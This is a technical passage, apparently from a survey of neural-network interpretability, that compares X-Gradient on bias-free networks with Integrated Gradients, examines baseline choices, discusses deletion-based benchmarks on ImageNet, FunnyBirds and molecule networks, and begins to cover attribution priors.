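Hesse and colleagues defend zero as a reasonable baseline because the output there is also zero, which makes it neutral. Sundararajan and colleagues had asked users to choose a baseline that scores near zero and conveys no signal. Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, object that a baseline rarely meets both requirements. When they gave a black image to DETR, a network that draws boxes around objects, it still produced boxes and class scores. They therefore drop the output requirement and choose the baseline from the input alone. On an X-DNN, the all-zero input always meets the output requirement, so the only open question is whether it reasonably represents the absence of signal.

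Cui and Fan think zero is a suitable baseline for images. They argue that people describe a picture by what it adds to a black one, and that models likewise work from pixel values, for which the implicit reference is 0. The point about models supports zero in whatever encoding the network receives. If the inputs are normalised, zero is the average colour, not black.

They also criticise methods that multiply gradients by a hidden layer's activations. These methods implicitly compare the activations with all zeros, but an ordinary network may have no identifiable input that produces those zeros. An X-DNN doesn't have this problem, because an all-zero input produces zeros at every hidden layer. Credits for pixels and hidden neurons therefore explain the same change in output.

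Another argument comes from *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026), which avoids input baselines and defines "no information" as a prediction that gives every class the same probability. If all the logits come from a bias-free network, the all-zero input meets this definition exactly, since softmax turns equal logits into equal probabilities.

A low score for a black image in an ordinary network reflects what the network learned, but an X-DNN gives the all-zero input a score of zero for any weights, including random ones. That score is therefore not evidence that the input lacks information. The constraint can also make predictions wrong. A bias-free network that predicts a disease from standardised measurements must give a patient whose measurements are all average a logit of zero, which is a probability of one half, however rare the disease is. Keeping the bias on the output layer solves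 this without affecting the match with Integrated Gradients, although the attributions then account for the difference between a patient's score and the average patient's.

A fixed baseline helps in practice because two analysts who use X-Gradient on the same network with the same encoding get the same numbers, and neither can try several baselines and report the most attractive map.

### What other baselines cost

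Sturmfels and colleagues compare several alternatives for photographs, and each has its own drawback:

- The image farthest from the input within the valid pixel range has no blind spot, but it contains a lot of information about the original.
- A blurred copy of the input is an intuitive picture of missing detail, but it favours pixels that differ from their neighbours.
- Random noise can happen to match the input at some pixels, which then get little credit.
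- Averaging over many noise images or training images reduces these accidents, but requires more samples and a choice of distribution.

They don't conclude which baseline is best, but the choice clearly matters. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* that on a ResNet-18, replacing a zero baseline with a blurred copy of the image raised Integrated Gradients' score from 0.156 to 0.304 in a test that removes and restores pixels.

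In general, none of these alternatives can be computed exactly in one pass, even on an X-DNN, because their paths don't follow rays from zero. The method that did best overall in Kavak and Wachinger's comparison averages Integrated Gradients over 16 noise images with 100 steps each, so it takes about 1,600 gradients per photograph. Martino and Tschiatschek gradually change the input until the class probabilities are equal, which also takes many steps. Expected Gradients can use a single gradient per input, but the result is then a random estimate.

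Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, propose a cheaper kind of averaging. They criticise the zero baseline for causing artefacts and for often lying far from real data, and average over baselines spread along the line from a starting point to the input. They prove that, for evenly spread baselines and a starting point of zero, the result is

xᵢ × ∫₀¹ α ∂ᵢF(αx) dα,

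which costs no more than ordinary Integrated Gradients. On an X-DNN the derivative is constant along this line and the remaining integral is ½, so the method gives exactly half of X-Gradient. One pass is enough, but the ranking is the same and features at zero still get nothing. Kamalov and colleagues also show that their weighting cuts the variance caused by random noise in the gradients to a third. For a linear function, however, the credits shrink to a half while the standard deviation of the noise shrinks only to 0.58, so the noise is larger relative to the credits.

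Two other routes keep the cost low. The first is to build the baseline into the network by subtracting a fixed x′ from every input before the first bias-free layer. The network then scales from x′, and the credits

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂ᵢF(x)

equal Integrated Gradients from x′ after one backward pass. Subtracting the average colour does this already. The baseline has to be the same for all inputs, which rules out blurred copies, and the developer must choose it before training.

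The second route works on an X-DNN that is already trained. Computing X-Gradient at the input and subtracting X-Gradient at the chosen baseline gives

xᵢ × ∂ᵢF(x) − x′ᵢ × ∂ᵢF(x′).

These credits add up to F(x) − F(x′), and the second term takes a single backward pass that can be reused for every input. They come from integrating along a bent path, from the baseline to zero and then to the input, so they differ from Integrated Gradients along the straight line. They can also give credit to a feature that has the same value in the baseline and the input. For ReLU(x₁ − x₂) at (3, 1) with a baseline of (0, 1), the bent path gives x₁ a credit of 3 and x₂ a credit of −1, although x₂ is 1 at both ends. The straight line gives them credits of 2 and 0.

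## Measured differences on trained networks

On a trained network, the difference between the two methods depends on how many kinks the path from zero crosses and how much the gradient jumps at each, so it has to be measured. Hesse and colleagues measured it on ImageNet, which contains photographs in 1,000 categories. They trained three image classifiers, AlexNet, VGG16 and a ResNet-50 without batch normalisation, each once with biases and once without. They computed input times gradient and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline for the validation photographs. The table gives the mean relative difference between the two.

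| Network | With biases | Without biases |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 93.8% | 0.0% |

Removing the biases brings the two methods almost together, as Proposition 3.2 predicts.

### What the percentages measure

For every pixel value in every image, Hesse and colleagues took the absolute difference between the two credits, divided it by the size of the Integrated Gradients credit, and averaged the results:

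mean of |IGᵢ(x) − xᵢ × ∂ᵢF(x)| / |IGᵢ(x)|.

An attribution of zero for every pixel would score exactly 100 per cent on this measure, so input times gradient on the ordinary VGG16 was hardly closer to Integrated Gradients than a blank map. But doubling every Integrated Gradients attribution would also score 100 per cent, even though the pixels would rank identically and the heat map would be the same after rescaling. The percentages therefore show that the attributions differ numerically, but not whether the heat maps look different. The only evidence on that is a few sample images, including a photograph of a reflex camera. The two methods' maps of the camera differ visibly on the ordinary AlexNet but look the same on the bias-free AlexNet.

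Both credits contain the factor xᵢ, which cancels in the ratio. If gᵢ is the derivative at the input and ḡᵢ its average along the path, each term is

|1 − gᵢ/ḡᵢ|.

A pixel in an empty corner therefore counts as much as one on the camera, even if both methods give it very little credit. For the two-neuron network with a bias of −1, the relative differences at (30, 10) are 11 and 3 per cent, with a mean of 7 per cent. At (3, 1), Integrated Gradients gives x₁ a credit of 0, so the measure would divide by zero.

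The figures for the ordinary networks are below 100 per cent, which is a little surprising because the ratio is enormous whenever ḡᵢ is close to zero and gᵢ is not, and a few such pixels can dominate the mean. If the two gradients were independent and normally distributed around zero, their ratio would have a Cauchy distribution, whose average absolute value is infinite, and the mean over a large set of images would be many times 100 per cent. Real gradients at the input and along the path are related, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that the evaluation limited the effect of tiny denominators, perhaps by adding a small constant, although the published formula contains none.

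The result for VGG16 also looks odd given Grabska-Barwińska's finding that setting the biases of a trained VGG-16 to zero barely changed its accuracy. A likely reason the biases affect the attributions so much more than the predictions is that even a small bias can move the point at which a neuron switches. When a neuron switches as the picture brightens, its output is near zero, so the logit barely changes, but the gradient jumps at every pixel the neuron depends on. Thousands of such switches can redistribute credit among individual pixels without changing the predicted class.

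### The number of steps

Hesse and colleagues computed Integrated Gradients with 128 steps, a number they chose by testing on AlexNet. They ran the method with powers of two from 1 to 256 steps and compared each result with a 300-step sum, the top of the range that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend. They judged the mean absolute difference to be negligible by about 128 steps.

The test used absolute differences, whereas the table uses relative ones. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and if they shared a logit of 15 equally, each would get 0.0001. Actual credits are larger because positive and negative ones cancel in the total, but a difference that looks small on a plot marked in thousandths may not be small compared with a typical credit. The supplement also has no convergence test for VGG16 or ResNet-50, so some of the 97.8 and 93.8 per cent could be integration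 error. Sundararajan and colleagues proposed comparing the sum of the credits with F(x) − F(0), which would have given some indication of how much.

### The error that remains without biases

The bias-free AlexNet and VGG16 show differences of 1.2 and 0.4 per cent between X-Gradient and Integrated Gradients, although the number of integration steps should make no difference on an X-DNN. Hesse and colleagues say these differences arise because they approximated Integrated Gradients numerically, while X-Gradient gives the exact integral.

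This explanation fails if numerical error is meant in the usual sense. A sum over steps is inaccurate when the gradient changes between steps, which doesn't happen on an X-DNN. In exact arithmetic, the difference would be 0 for any number of steps and any weights, as long as the weights add up to one and no step falls on the zero input.

It is unclear where the steps fall, because the paper and its supplement don't specify the integration rule, and the README that Hesse and colleagues published with their code shows only how to compute X-Gradient. Captum, which many people use to compute Integrated Gradients, offers variants of the simple sum, some of which include the starting point, and Gauss-Legendre quadrature, whose points all lie strictly inside the path. Any explanation of the remaining error is therefore an inference from the published figures, and three explanations are plausible.

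One possible explanation is a step at zero, where every ReLU is exactly at its kink and software usually returns a gradient of 0. With 128 equally weighted points, one would contribute nothing, so Integrated Gradients would be 127/128 of its correct value and the relative difference would be 1/127, or 0.8 per cent. The trapezoidal rule gives the end points half weight, so with 128 intervals the difference would be 1/255, or 0.4 per cent, which matches the figure for VGG16. But this error would shrink every credit by the same factor on every network. The difference for ResNet-50 rounds to 0.0, so a step at zero cannot be the explanation if the same code produced all three figures. The error would also be too small to explain the 1.2 per cent for AlexNet.

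Rounding is another possible cause. If a neuron's positive and negative terms almost cancel, its weighted sum may be just above zero at full brightness but, because of rounding, just below zero in one of the dimmed copies. This barely changes the output, since the neuron was contributing almost nothing, but it does change the gradient. For ReLU(x₁ − x₂) with x₁ slightly larger than x₂, the gradient is (1, −1) when the neuron is on and (0, 0) when it is off. Max pooling can have a similar problem if rounding reverses the order of two nearly equal values.

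How often this happens depends on the precision of the arithmetic, which the supplement doesn't give. It lists the hardware as an Nvidia A100, which can run convolutions in a format called TF32 that keeps about three significant decimal digits instead of the usual seven. The experiments used PyTorch, which ran convolutions in TF32 by default on this hardware at the time. Three digits would leave far more neurons at risk of flipping than seven. But ResNet-50 has the smallest difference of the three networks, even though it has many more layers than AlexNet and so more opportunities for rounding errors to build up.

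The remaining possible cause is division by tiny credits, which can magnify an existing difference but cannot create one. Suppose one pixel value in 10,000 has a gradient so close to zero that a rounding error changes it by 120 times its own size, while all the others are exact. The mean relative difference is then 1.2 per cent, even though the heat map looks perfect. A few flipped neurons combined with small denominators seem the most likely source of the error on AlexNet and VGG16. Why ResNet-50 is unaffected remains an open question.

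Two checks could distinguish these explanations. If a step at zero were responsible, the ratio of Integrated Gradients credit to X-Gradient credit would be the same at every pixel, slightly below 1. If rounding were responsible, most pixels would be almost exact and a few would be badly wrong. The second check is to take the gradient only at a half, a quarter and an eighth of full brightness. Binary arithmetic can halve a number without rounding it, so the flips should disappear if rounding causes them.

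### Scaling the contrast

Hesse and colleagues also tested the networks on lower-contrast photographs, multiplying the normalised validation images by smaller and smaller factors and recording how often each network's top prediction was correct. The ordinary AlexNet's accuracy fell sharply, while the bias-free AlexNet's stayed the same. The researchers had trained neither network to cope with low contrast.

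The second result follows from the algebra, since multiplying all the logits by the same positive factor leaves their order unchanged. If a bias-free network gives three classes logits of 6, 4 and 1, multiplying the image by 0.3 reduces them to 1.8, 1.2 and 0.3. The first class still has the highest logit, but its softmax probability falls from 0.88 to 0.56. In a network with biases, part of each logit may stay fixed while the rest shrinks, so the order can change. If the logits of two classes are 5a and 3a + 1, where a is the contrast, they are 5 and 4 at full contrast but 1.5 and 1.9 at a contrast of 0.3.

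The bias in that example could be on the output layer, where it doesn't affect the match between the two attribution methods. Predictions stay the same under contrast changes only if this bias is also removed or is equal for every class.

Because the algebra holds for any weights, a bias-free network with random weights would pass the same test. The flat accuracy curve confirms that the network is homogeneous, but it is not evidence that training without biases teaches a network to recognise faded objects. Nor does the result cover a photograph taken in dim light. If m and s are the average and the spread used to normalise a colour, then multiplying a raw pixel value p by a turns the normalised value into

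(ap − m)/s = a × (p − m)/s − (1 − a) × m/s.

The first term is the contrast change from the experiment. The second is a constant shift, which is −1.48 for the red channel at a = 0.3 with the usual ImageNet constants. An X-DNN's prediction is not guaranteed to stay the same when its inputs are shifted, so dimming the raw photograph can change it.

On the bias-free AlexNet, lowering the image's contrast shrinks the X-Gradient credits by the same factor as the logits, so the rescaled heat map stays the same. On the ordinary AlexNet, the sample maps from both methods change with the contrast. At lower contrast, Integrated Gradients follows a shorter path from zero, where the biases have a larger effect relative to the image.

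### The price in accuracy

A bias lets a neuron respond at a threshold other than zero, so one would expect a network without biases to perform worse. Hesse and colleagues report top-5 accuracy, the share of photographs for which the correct category is among the network's five highest-scoring.

| Network | With biases | Without biases | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 0.67 |
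| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 0.19 |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56% | 91.12% | 1.44 |

Hesse and colleagues call the loss marginal. For VGG16, it is about as large as the sampling error expected when comparing two networks on 50,000 photographs. The loss for ResNet-50 is harder to dismiss, because its top-5 error rises from 7.44 to 8.88 per cent, an increase of nearly a fifth. The researchers trained only one network per setting, citing energy use and their expectation that results would vary little between runs. The table therefore doesn't separate the effect of the biases from random variation between training runs.

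They guess that the loss is so small because the network learns "some kind of layer averaging strategy" to compensate, but they did not test this. Such a strategy could work because the average activation of a large layer is probably similar from one photograph to the next, so a later neuron could subtract a multiple of it as a nearly constant threshold. This threshold would still grow and shrink with the contrast of the image, as the proof requires. They recommend checking whether a given model can do without biases before relying on the method, since the results may not carry over.

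A later study, *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024), found a larger loss of accuracy. Top-1 accuracy, which counts only the first guess, was 76.12 per cent for a standard ResNet-50, 75.81 for one without batch normalisation, and 73.51 for one with neither batch normalisation nor biases. Removing the biases therefore lowered accuracy by 2.30 points, and the whole conversion lowered it by 2.61. To prepare for a test of explanations, Hesse and colleagues then trained all three networks for another 30 epochs on photographs, half of which had one patch blanked out. Afterwards the scores were 76.92, 75.14 and 73.28 per cent. The loss from removing the biases had shrunk to 1.86 points, but the loss from the whole conversion had grown to 3.64.

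Converting ResNet-50 so that input times gradient exactly equals Integrated Gradients lowers its accuracy by a few percentage points relative to the standard network. This loss is larger than the gain from doubling the number of layers, since the standard ResNet-50 was only 1.26 points less accurate than ResNet-101 before the extra training.

### Where the methods agree without the conversion

Some networks need no conversion because they behave almost linearly on their data. Ancona and colleagues found one in a test on IMDB film reviews. The network represented each of the 5,000 most frequent words by 32 numbers and passed reviews of up to 500 words through a single hidden layer of 250 ReLU neurons. It correctly classified 87.3 per cent of reviews as favourable or unfavourable.

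They blanked out random sets of words and measured the correlation between the change in the output and the sum of those words' credits. For input times gradient, Integrated Gradients and the other methods in the study, the correlation was close to its maximum for nearly every number of words removed. They concluded that each word contributed to the output independently of its context, which made the network nearly linear and the methods equivalent. A high correlation is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of the credits, because it would be just as high if one method's credits were all a fixed multiple of another's.

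The nearly linear network was as accurate as an LSTM, a network that reads the words in order and multiplies some of its internal signals together. Both reached 87.3 per cent accuracy on the same reviews. Even when two models predict equally well, the choice of architecture can therefore determine whether input times gradient, which takes less computation than Integrated Gradients, is adequate.

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, provide a cleaner contrast between a linear model and a small nonlinear one. They used GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, and a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal activations as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given text. They trained two small classifiers, called probes, on these features to tell positive from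 negative film-review sentences. The linear probe could use all 32,768 features. The nonlinear probe had a hidden layer of 32 ReLU neurons and used 116 features that were active in at least 5 per cent of the sentences and had a non-zero weight in the linear probe.

The study compared Integrated Gradients with the gradient at the input multiplied by each feature's change from the baseline, and with SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features by averaging each feature's effect over many combinations of the others. On the linear probe, the three methods are algebraically identical. Only the comparison with SHAP tests the code there, because the study computed both gradient methods from the same formula. The largest difference from SHAP was 0.000000632.

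For the ReLU probe, Xie and Al-Moubayed ranked the 116 features by the size of their credits and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones.

| Methods compared | Linear probe | ReLU probe |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients and the single gradient | 1.000 | 0.804 |
| Integrated Gradients and SHAP | 1.000 | 0.617 |
| The single gradient and SHAP | 1.000 | 0.418 |

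A single layer of 32 neurons was enough to make the two gradient methods give different results, though they still agreed with each other better than either did with SHAP. The figure of 0.804 probably overstates how well the gradients themselves match, because both methods multiply by the same change in the feature, so a feature that moves far from the baseline tends to rank high in both lists. The ReLU probe was no more accurate than the linear one, at 73.5 per cent against 76.1, though it had far fewer features to work with.

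These correlations can't be compared directly with the ImageNet percentages. If every credit from one method were 1.79 times its counterpart from the other, the relative difference would be 79 per cent, the figure for AlexNet, but the rank correlation would still be 1.

Biases alone cannot explain the divergence on the ReLU probe, because the baseline was not zero. Xie and Al-Moubayed used the average of 100 training sentences. About 87 per cent of the feature values are zero, and a zero baseline would have given them all zero attribution. With the average baseline, removing the probe's biases would not have guaranteed that the two methods agreed.

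## Deletion tests of explanation quality

Comparing two attribution methods shows how much they agree, but not which one better reflects what the network does. Deletion tests compare attributions with the network's behaviour. The tester removes parts of the input, usually by replacing them with a neutral value, and checks whether removing the parts given the most credit reduces the output the most.

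In single deletion, the tester removes one region at a time, puts it back before removing the next, and correlates the drops in the output with the regions' credits. In incremental deletion, the tester removes more and more of the input in order of credit and tracks the output.

As the two-neuron network showed, exact Integrated Gradients credits need not match the effect of deleting one feature. They can also rank the features differently, as with F = max(x₁, x₂) + x₃ at (3, 2, 2), where the output is 5. The function is homogeneous of degree one, so input times gradient and Integrated Gradients both give credits of 3, 0 and 2. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by only 1, because x₂ becomes the maximum. Setting x₂ to zero changes nothing, and setting x₃ to zero lowers the output by 2. The credits rank x₁ first, but the drops rank x₃ first. The rankings differ because Integrated Gradients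 shrinks all the features together, whereas the test removes one and leaves the rest unchanged. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that single deletion assumes each region acts independently, which need not be true of the real network.

### Altered images

The main weakness of deletion tests is that an altered image may be unlike anything in the network's training data. If the output falls after the tester blanks out part of a photograph, the cause may be the loss of important information or just the unfamiliar blank area.

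Grabska-Barwińska notes that removing scattered pixels creates fine-grained patterns, which tend to ruin a network's predictions wherever the patterns fall. On VGG-16, removing about 4 per cent of the image signal, starting with a map's highest-ranked pixels, was enough to change the predicted class whichever explanation method produced the map. Grabska-Barwińska therefore compared each map with maps the same method made for other images. These have a similar texture but highlight the wrong places, so they show how much of the damage comes from the pattern itself.

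Another remedy, used by the ROAR protocol, is to retrain the network on the altered images after each round of deletion. However, each attribution method is then tested on a different network. The shape of the deleted area can also reveal the class, for example when the deleted pixels form the outline of a bird.

### Masking scores on AlexNet

For their 2021 paper, Hesse and colleagues adapted four masking scores from earlier work on explaining tree models. They replaced the removed pixels with pixels from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph, but did not train the networks on such images. Each score is the area under a curve that follows the network as more pixels are masked:

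- "Keep positive" masks all pixels with negative credit, then masks the positive ones from smallest to largest. The logit should stay high.
- "Keep negative" does the same with the signs reversed, so the logit should stay low.
- "Keep absolute" keeps the pixels with the largest credits of either sign for longest. Accuracy should stay high.
- "Remove absolute" masks those pixels first, so accuracy should fall quickly.

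The table gives the results for the bias-free AlexNet.

| Method | Gradients per image | Keep positive (higher is better) | Keep negative (lower is better) | Keep absolute (higher is better) | Remove absolute (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-Gradient | 1 | 7.38 | 2.21 | 21.83 | 11.68 |
| Integrated Gradients | 128 | 7.38 | 2.21 | 21.79 | 11.68 |
| Expected Gradients, one sample | 1 | 5.41 | 3.19 | 19.47 | 13.19 |
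| Gradient alone | 1 | 3.87 | 4.34 | 19.75 | 11.25 |
| Random credits | none | 3.81 | 3.81 | 13.52 | 13.50 |

Proposition 3.2 implies the tie between the first two rows, so comparing X-Gradient with the other one-gradient methods is more informative. X-Gradient beats single-sample Expected Gradients on all four scores and the gradient alone on three. The gradient alone is best on "remove absolute" but worse than random credits on "keep negative".

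The experiment does not test input times gradient on the ordinary AlexNet. It therefore shows that input times gradient matches Integrated Gradients after the conversion, but not how much worse it would have done without the conversion.

Scores from the two networks can't be compared directly. On the ordinary AlexNet, Integrated Gradients scored 7.57, 1.67, 25.22 and 11.12, which is better on every measure. But the first two scores depend on the scale of the logits. Doubling the weights and biases in the last layer would double both scores without changing any predicted class. The other two depend on the network's accuracy and its robustness to blur.

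A rough correction is to divide each score by the score for random credits on the same network. Integrated Gradients then still does slightly better on the ordinary network than on the one without biases, with ratios of 2.06 and 1.94 on "keep positive" and 1.79 and 1.61 on "keep absolute". The masking scores are therefore no evidence that removing the biases improves explanations.

### Deleting one patch at a time

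The 2024 benchmark by Hesse and colleagues solves the problem of unfamiliar images by making the training images match the test images. It divides each ImageNet photograph into 16 patches and replaces one patch at a time with zeros, which represent the average colour after normalisation. For each patch, the benchmark records how much the correct class's logit drops and sums the credits inside the patch. An image's score is Spearman's correlation between the 16 drops and the 16 sums, and the final score is the average over the validation set.

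Before the test, each network was fine-tuned on photographs, half of which had one random patch blanked out. The test compares the intact image with each of its 16 damaged versions, so intact and damaged images have equal weight in testing, as they did in training. The position of the blank patch is unrelated to the image's content, so it can't reveal the class, and the same fine-tuned network can be used for every attribution method.

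Fine-tuning made ResNet-50 better at handling missing patches. When the patch whose removal hurt accuracy most was missing, the network classified 54.0 per cent of images correctly, up from 41.9 per cent before fine-tuning. It also remained similar to the original network. Their probabilities for the correct class differed by 0.049 on average, compared with 0.133 between the original ResNet-50 and VGG-16.

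The table shows scores with and without this fine-tuning. Grad-CAM makes a coarse map from the network's last convolutional layer. BagNet, like the B-cos networks, has a built-in explanation.

| Explanation | Without fine-tuning | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 0.056 | 0.070 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.208 | 0.196 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.342 | 0.236 |
| Integrated Gradients, uniform baseline | 0.261 | 0.255 |
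| B-cos ResNet-50 | – | 0.314 |
| BagNet-33 | – | 0.797 |

On the ordinary ResNet-50, input times gradient scores about a third as high as Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline, and both scores are low. A random ranking of the 16 patches would give an average correlation of 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.26 across images. A mean of 0.196 over 50,000 photographs is clearly better than chance, but too low to trust the order of the patches in any one photograph.

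The uniform baseline, which X-Gradient can't use, fills the reference image with random values and scores higher than the zero baseline. This surprised Hesse and colleagues because the test deletes patches by setting them to zero, which should favour a zero baseline.

SmoothGrad, a common method that reduces noise in heat maps by averaging them over noisy copies of the image, lowered the scores. Input times gradient fell to −0.005, and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline fell to 0.049.

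BagNet scores so much higher partly because the test suits its design. BagNet extracts features from small areas of the image, 33 pixels across, and applies a linear classifier to them. Deleting a patch therefore mostly removes the evidence from that patch and leaves the rest of the calculation largely unchanged, which is close to the independence that single deletion assumes.

The benchmark's rankings hardly depend on how the deleted patches are filled or on the random seed used for fine-tuning. Filling the patches with random values or a blur instead of zeros gave rankings that correlated with the original at 0.99 and 0.96, respectively. Five fine-tuning runs with different seeds also gave almost the same order. With 64 patches instead of 16, however, most methods scored between 0 and 0.06, so the test barely separated them.

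### Why protocols rank methods differently

Fine-tuning lowers Grad-CAM's score by about a third but hardly changes the score of Integrated Gradients. This changes which method ranks first among those for ordinary networks, from Grad-CAM before fine-tuning, when the altered images are unfamiliar to the network, to Integrated Gradients with a uniform baseline afterward.

The amount deleted also affects the results. In the incremental test by Hesse and colleagues, which removes the image in 32 steps, Grad-CAM scored 0.537, Integrated Gradients from zero 0.162 and input times gradient 0.124. These scores are on a different scale from the correlations. Ignoring the signs of the credits raised the score for Integrated Gradients to 0.264 and for input times gradient to 0.242. In the patch benchmark, it raised the score for input times gradient from 0.070 to 0.103 but lowered the score for Integrated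 Gradients from 0.196 to 0.111.

They traced the conflict to the usual practice of computing the attribution only once, for the intact image, even though little of that image is left by the later steps. When they recomputed the attributions after every step, the signed versions of input times gradient and Integrated Gradients improved and became the best methods in the test. They suggest that the sign matters most when the altered image is still close to the original, as when only one patch is missing.

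A third difference is what the test treats as a feature. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses computer-generated birds from 50 invented species, which differ in their beaks, wings, feet, eyes and tails. The software can render a bird without its beak, so the tester removes a meaningful part instead of a square of pixels. The training set includes birds with missing parts, so these test images also resemble the training data.

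The FunnyBirds single-deletion score rescales the rank correlation so that 0.5 means no relationship. On an ordinary ResNet-50, input times gradient scored 0.545 and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline scored 0.587, which correspond to correlations of only 0.09 and 0.17. Integrated Gradients with the uniform baseline scored 0.562, lower than with the zero baseline, whereas on photographs the uniform baseline did better. This difference may be partly due to chance, since training ResNet-50 a second time changed the Integrated Gradients score by 0.022, almost as much as the gap between the two baselines.

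Input times gradient nevertheless scored below Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline in all four protocols on ResNet-50. On FunnyBirds, the gap was wider on VGG16 and a vision transformer than on ResNet-50. Input times gradient scored 0.55 on VGG16 and 0.51 on the vision transformer, while Integrated Gradients scored 0.67 and 0.65.

### Molecules with a known answer

Deletion is unnecessary if the tester already knows which features a network uses. In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) set the weights of 14 networks by hand so that each detects a particular group of atoms in a molecule. They therefore know which atoms should receive credit. Their main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen atom from the group ranks above a randomly chosen atom outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one 0.5.

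Each network had two alternative final steps that led to the same classifications. The first takes a maximum over the atoms and can produce arbitrarily large outputs. The second combines the atoms' signals and caps the output at 1.

| Final step | Input times gradient | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum, no cap | 0.971 | 0.971 |
| Capped at 1 | 0.500 | 0.999 |

The cap causes the same saturation problem as in 1 − ReLU(1 − x), in networks that correctly classified millions of real molecules. Input times gradient gives every atom zero credit.

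Without the cap, the two methods' mean scores differ by at most 0.002 for each of the 14 networks. Proposition 3.2 may explain part of this agreement. These networks multiply signals together, so any without biases are homogeneous of a degree above one, and the two methods rank the atoms identically for them. Both methods score lower when a molecule contains several copies of the group, because the maximum passes the gradient to only one of them.

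Integrated Gradients also makes mistakes. For one of the capped networks, it ranked at least one irrelevant atom too high in about 15 per cent of the molecules that contained the group. Matuszek and colleagues traced such errors to a stretch of the path just before the real input, where the network is close to recognising the group. There, a little extra signal from a neighbouring atom raises the output, even though that atom doesn't affect the final classification. An X-DNN can't have this problem because its gradient doesn't change along the path.

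They then rebuilt one network with extra layers that passed on redundant signals from neighbouring atoms. It still classified the molecules correctly, but the share of molecules for which Integrated Gradients ranked the atoms perfectly fell from 100 to 7.6 per cent.

On a more conventional network, which detects fluorine together with a carbon-oxygen double bond, both methods scored 0.708 and neither produced a perfect ranking for any of 9,999 molecules. One reason is that this network represents oxygen as a vector of zeros, identical to the baseline, so neither method gives the oxygen atom any credit, even though the network needs it to detect the bond. Matuszek and colleagues warn against using their benchmark to declare one method better than another, because hand-built networks can show how a method fails, but not how often it would fail on trained networks.

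### The quality that X-Gradient inherits

X-Gradient explains an X-DNN exactly as well as Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline does. Whether converting a network to an X-DNN is worthwhile therefore also depends on how well Integrated Gradients explains the converted network.

In the 2024 benchmark by Hesse and colleagues, removing batch normalisation from ResNet-50 raised the scores of all the methods examined, and removing the remaining biases raised almost all of them further. The pattern was the same for VGG-16. Hesse and colleagues published these comparisons as plots without exact scores, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The conversion also lowers accuracy, and less accurate networks tended to have better explanations across the benchmark, so part of the gain may come from the network computing a simpler function.

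FunnyBirds includes the comparison missing from the AlexNet experiment, between X-Gradient on a bias-free ResNet-50 and both methods on an ordinary one. Besides single deletion, the table shows two broader scores. Completeness, which here differs from the axiom, measures whether the explanation picks out the parts that matter and leaves out those that don't. Contrastivity measures whether explanations for different species highlight different parts.

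| Method and network | Single deletion | Completeness score | Contrastivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient, ordinary | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Integrated Gradients, ordinary | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| X-Gradient, bias-free | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.87 |

X-Gradient beats input times gradient on all three scores. Its lead over Integrated Gradients on single deletion is smaller than the variation between training runs, and its contrastivity is clearly lower than that of Integrated Gradients. Converting the network therefore closes most of the gap between input times gradient and Integrated Gradients, and still requires only one gradient per image. However, a single-deletion score of 0.60 corresponds to a rank correlation of only 0.2.

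Grabska-Barwińska found less benefit. Removing ResNet-50's biases improved its signed maps at some hidden layers, but not at the input, where X-Gradient assigns its credits, or at the top two layers, which produced the best maps. Grabska-Barwińska concluded that an explanation can be useful even if its credits don't add up exactly to the output. The study did not train the networks on altered images, so its results are not directly comparable with those of the 2024 benchmark.

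## Training with the cheaper method

A deletion test needs attributions only for a finished network. Some training methods need a new attribution for every example at every step, so the amount of computation each one takes matters far more. These methods add an attribution prior, which is a penalty on the network's attributions, to the ordinary training loss. For example, if most photographs of bicycles also show people, a classifier may learn to recognise bicycles by their riders. Penalising attributions to pixels outside the bicycle can discourage this.

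Hesse and colleagues write the quantity to minimise as

(1/N) × Σ L(F; x, y) + λ × Ω(A(F, x)),

where the sum covers both terms and runs over N training examples x with labels y. L is the usual loss for wrong predictions, A(F, x) is the attribution, Ω condenses the attribution into one number, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

To reduce the penalty, the training algorithm has to differentiate the attribution with respect to the network's weights. X-Gradient contains a derivative, so this requires a second derivative. The code that Hesse and colleagues published keeps a record of the first backward pass so that it can be differentiated. ImageNet has about 1.2 million training photographs, so 100 passes through them require about 120 million attributions. At 128 steps per attribution, Integrated Gradients would need about 15 billion gradients.

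### Expected Gradients

The earliest attribution prior, by Ross and colleagues, penalised the plain gradient at features that people had marked as irrelevant. This takes little compute, but it can miss features whose effect has saturated. Later work penalised Integrated Gradients instead, and Liu and Avci found that this could make training 30 times slower.

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, proposed Expected Gradients to reduce this cost. The attribution for feature i is the average of

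(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

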